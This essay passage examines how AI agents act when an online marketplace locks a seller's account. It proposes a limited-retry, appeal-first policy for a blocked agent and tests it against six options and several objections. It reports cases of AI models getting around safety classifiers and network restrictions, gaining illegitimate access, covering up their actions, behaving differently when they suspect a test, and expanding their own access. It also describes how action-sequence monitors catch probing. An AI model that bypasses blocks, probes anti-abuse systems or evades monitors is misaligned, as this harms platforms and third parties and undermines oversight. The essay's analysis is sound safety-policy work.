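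### How often it happens

Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5 and found that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can involve hundreds. The model made these attempts to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding agent, all by earlier versions of the model.

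These rates are low partly because most completions never meet a block. If one completion in 1,000 did, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that the model tried to get around 10% of the blocks it met. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of completions that meet a block, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rate per block. That rate is the relevant one for a seller whose account is already locked, and the bypass rates of Lian and colleagues are closer to it.

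Anthropic's staff also use Claude mostly for work such as coding and research, and probably rarely ask it to recover locked shops. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is more relevant because some of its cases involved real organisations' websites, including those of US government agencies. Claude had worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and had submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the earlier intrusions. They still show that the behaviour can affect third parties who never agreed to take part in a test.

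Better training has reduced the problem but not ended it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) calls Mythos Preview the company's best-aligned model up to that point, but warns that it sometimes takes concerning actions to work around obstacles and that its greater skill makes it better at this. Anthropic had seen the model expand its own access when blocked during training, so the model may have learned part of the habit there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models to "low" from "very low", after the intrusions made the company less certain.

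Pre-release tests can miss such behaviour. Anthropic's automated audits had trouble imitating long sessions on networked computers, where the worst incidents with Mythos Preview occurred. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. As cheema reports, Anthropic's investigators found that awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but the company said little about how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

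OpenAI responded to its incidents by pausing internal access and building a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. This is a good way to detect probing, because one login attempt looks harmless and only the series reveals its purpose. In replays of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity.

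When the monitor flags a possible bypass, it can pause the session and prompt the user to choose whether to continue. This works when the user is an OpenAI employee whose own restrictions are at stake, but it works badly for a locked account because the user wants the lock removed, so a fraudster would click "continue".

### A policy for a blocked agent

The following policy tries to fill the gap in the published rules:

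1. Classify the block as a fault or a denial, and treat it as a denial if the evidence is unclear.
2. If the platform has not explicitly refused access, make at most two truthful login attempts: one with nothing changed, after a wait, and one after correcting every error in the principal's records.
3. Use the platform's official channels, and outside complaint bodies where they exist.
4. Never give false information to anyone.
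5. Stop trying to regain access after an explicit refusal, except by asking the platform to change its decision.
6. Tell the principal what the agent tried, what happened and what remains open.

The limit of two attempts applies to the lock as a whole, so a new session or a second copy of the agent doesn't get two more. The agent may try once more if the platform invites another attempt, or after the date the platform gives for the lock to end. Reformatting a true address that a form has rejected doesn't count as an attempt.

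Correcting everything before the second attempt matters because it limits what the agent learns about the cause of the lock. Suppose the seller's address, phone number and bank card are all out of date. If the agent logs in after each correction, it may learn which outdated detail caused the lock, and any other copy of the agent with access to its notes would learn it too. If it corrects all three and then logs in once, it learns only whether the account is open, which is all the seller needs.

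An agent should not try to log in again after an explicit refusal such as "You may no longer sell here", because a retry would reveal nothing new. A notice of "unusual activity" is different because it may describe a temporary lock. If a CAPTCHA appears during a permitted attempt, the agent should hand control to the seller. If she declines to solve it, the agent moves on to the official channels.

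Only parts of this policy come from published rules. The ban on false information follows Anthropic's rule against deceiving third parties, and the report to the principal follows OpenAI's requirement that models be truthful about what they do. Stopping at a refusal extends Anthropic's advice about safeguards to another company's anti-abuse system, which Anthropic has not clearly done. Handing over CAPTCHAs follows the practice OpenAI described for Operator. The presumption of denial, the limit of two, the single attempt after all corrections and the carrying of the count from one session to the next are proposals.

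Developers shouldn't rely on a written instruction alone to enforce the limit, because one worked poorly for Lian and colleagues. A simple counter in the software that runs the agent could stop a third login without judging the agent's motives. It couldn't detect a false address, so developers would still need to use training and monitoring for that.

### Applying it to the seller's six options

| Option | Verdict | Condition |
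|---|---|---|
| Read the help pages | Allowed | If the site turns agents away, the seller reads them herself |
| Wait and retry once | Allowed | Same true details, and no explicit refusal |
| Correct the address | Allowed | The new address is true and the seller may still edit her details |
| File an appeal | Allowed and usually the best option | The seller approves the text, which mentions the agent |
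| Send varied attempts | Not allowed | The platform could permit it as an agreed test |
| Return under an unconnected identity | Not allowed | None for an agent working around a lock |

Reading the help pages comes first because it may make the other steps unnecessary. The pages may state how long a lock typically lasts or list the documents the marketplace accepts. Reading them also reveals nothing about how the marketplace's classifier works.

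Before the plain retry, the agent should wait for the period given in the platform's help pages, or a day if they give none. The one-day default is as arbitrary as the limit of two, so the agent should use the platform's own figure whenever it can find one.

The agent should correct the address whether or not this reopens the account. If the lock also stops the seller from editing her details, she can send the new address with her appeal.

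An appeal is the only step an agent can still take after every kind of refusal, so the agent should put most of its effort into the appeal rather than into repeated login attempts, even if each attempt is honest.

Varying the attempts is probing even if each detail is true, so a rule against false information would not prevent it. If the seller asks for this, the agent should decline that part of the request, explain that probing could make her position worse, and offer to look for errors in her records instead.

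Returning under another identity breaks most of the rules. It works only if the marketplace doesn't link the new account to the old one. A second account isn't always dishonest, since some marketplaces let one person run two shops if she declares both.

### Objections to the policy

An agent that follows this policy will sometimes leave an innocent seller without income for weeks, when it might have reopened her shop in an hour without harming the marketplace. Anthropic's constitution says that being unhelpful has real drawbacks. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its new monitor conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt less.

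Some caution is wasteful, and developers should remove it. An agent that sees the word "locked" and tells the seller it can't help has skipped every step that would help her. An agent also shouldn't ask her permission before reading each help page. But developers can't relax the policy's two firm prohibitions, on varied attempts and false identities, for honest users alone, because the agent can't tell which users are honest. If the harm is urgent, as with the bank customer who needs money for medicine, the agent should tell her that the normal process may be too slow and help her reach a person by phone.

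Some users will certainly also switch to a less scrupulous agent, and fraudsters have the strongest reason to. This reduces the good one developer can do alone, but switching takes effort. If half of the invented platform's 4,500 abusive users switched, the policy would still deny help to the other 2,250. An honest seller who switches may get her shop back sooner, but she gives the marketplace a genuine reason to ban her.

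Commercial pressure is the more serious part of this objection, because a developer that loses customers over locked accounts will be tempted to loosen its rules. A shared standard would help, as would faster appeals for agents with a record of respecting locks. Signed requests could make such appeals possible, but platforms have given little indication that they will offer them, and without them careful developers bear most of the losses.

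Developers have reason to support such a standard because they run anti-abuse systems too. Anthropic accepts that the classifiers protecting Claude Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests, because it wants a wider safety margin. It would have little basis for objecting to customers who work around those classifiers if its own agents worked around a marketplace's anti-abuse systems.

The limit of two attempts is arbitrary, and a third honest login would rarely hurt anyone. If all 9,475 blocked users sent an agent that made two attempts, the marketplace would receive 18,950 logins, a third fewer than the 28,425 queries it would receive if each agent made three varied attempts. Most of the benefit comes from restricting what the agent may submit rather than how many times it may try.

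A fixed limit on attempts is useful mainly because it is set before the agent has a reason to continue. An agent that decides after each failure whether to try again may interpret the evidence in favour of continuing, as Anthropic's models did in the intrusions. The number is arbitrary, but so is a speed limit of 30, and drivers can follow that without arguing about each street. The platform can choose the number better than the developer can, because it knows how many attempts honest users normally need. If the platform's lock message gave that number and the date when the lock ends, the agent could follow the platform's limit instead of its own.
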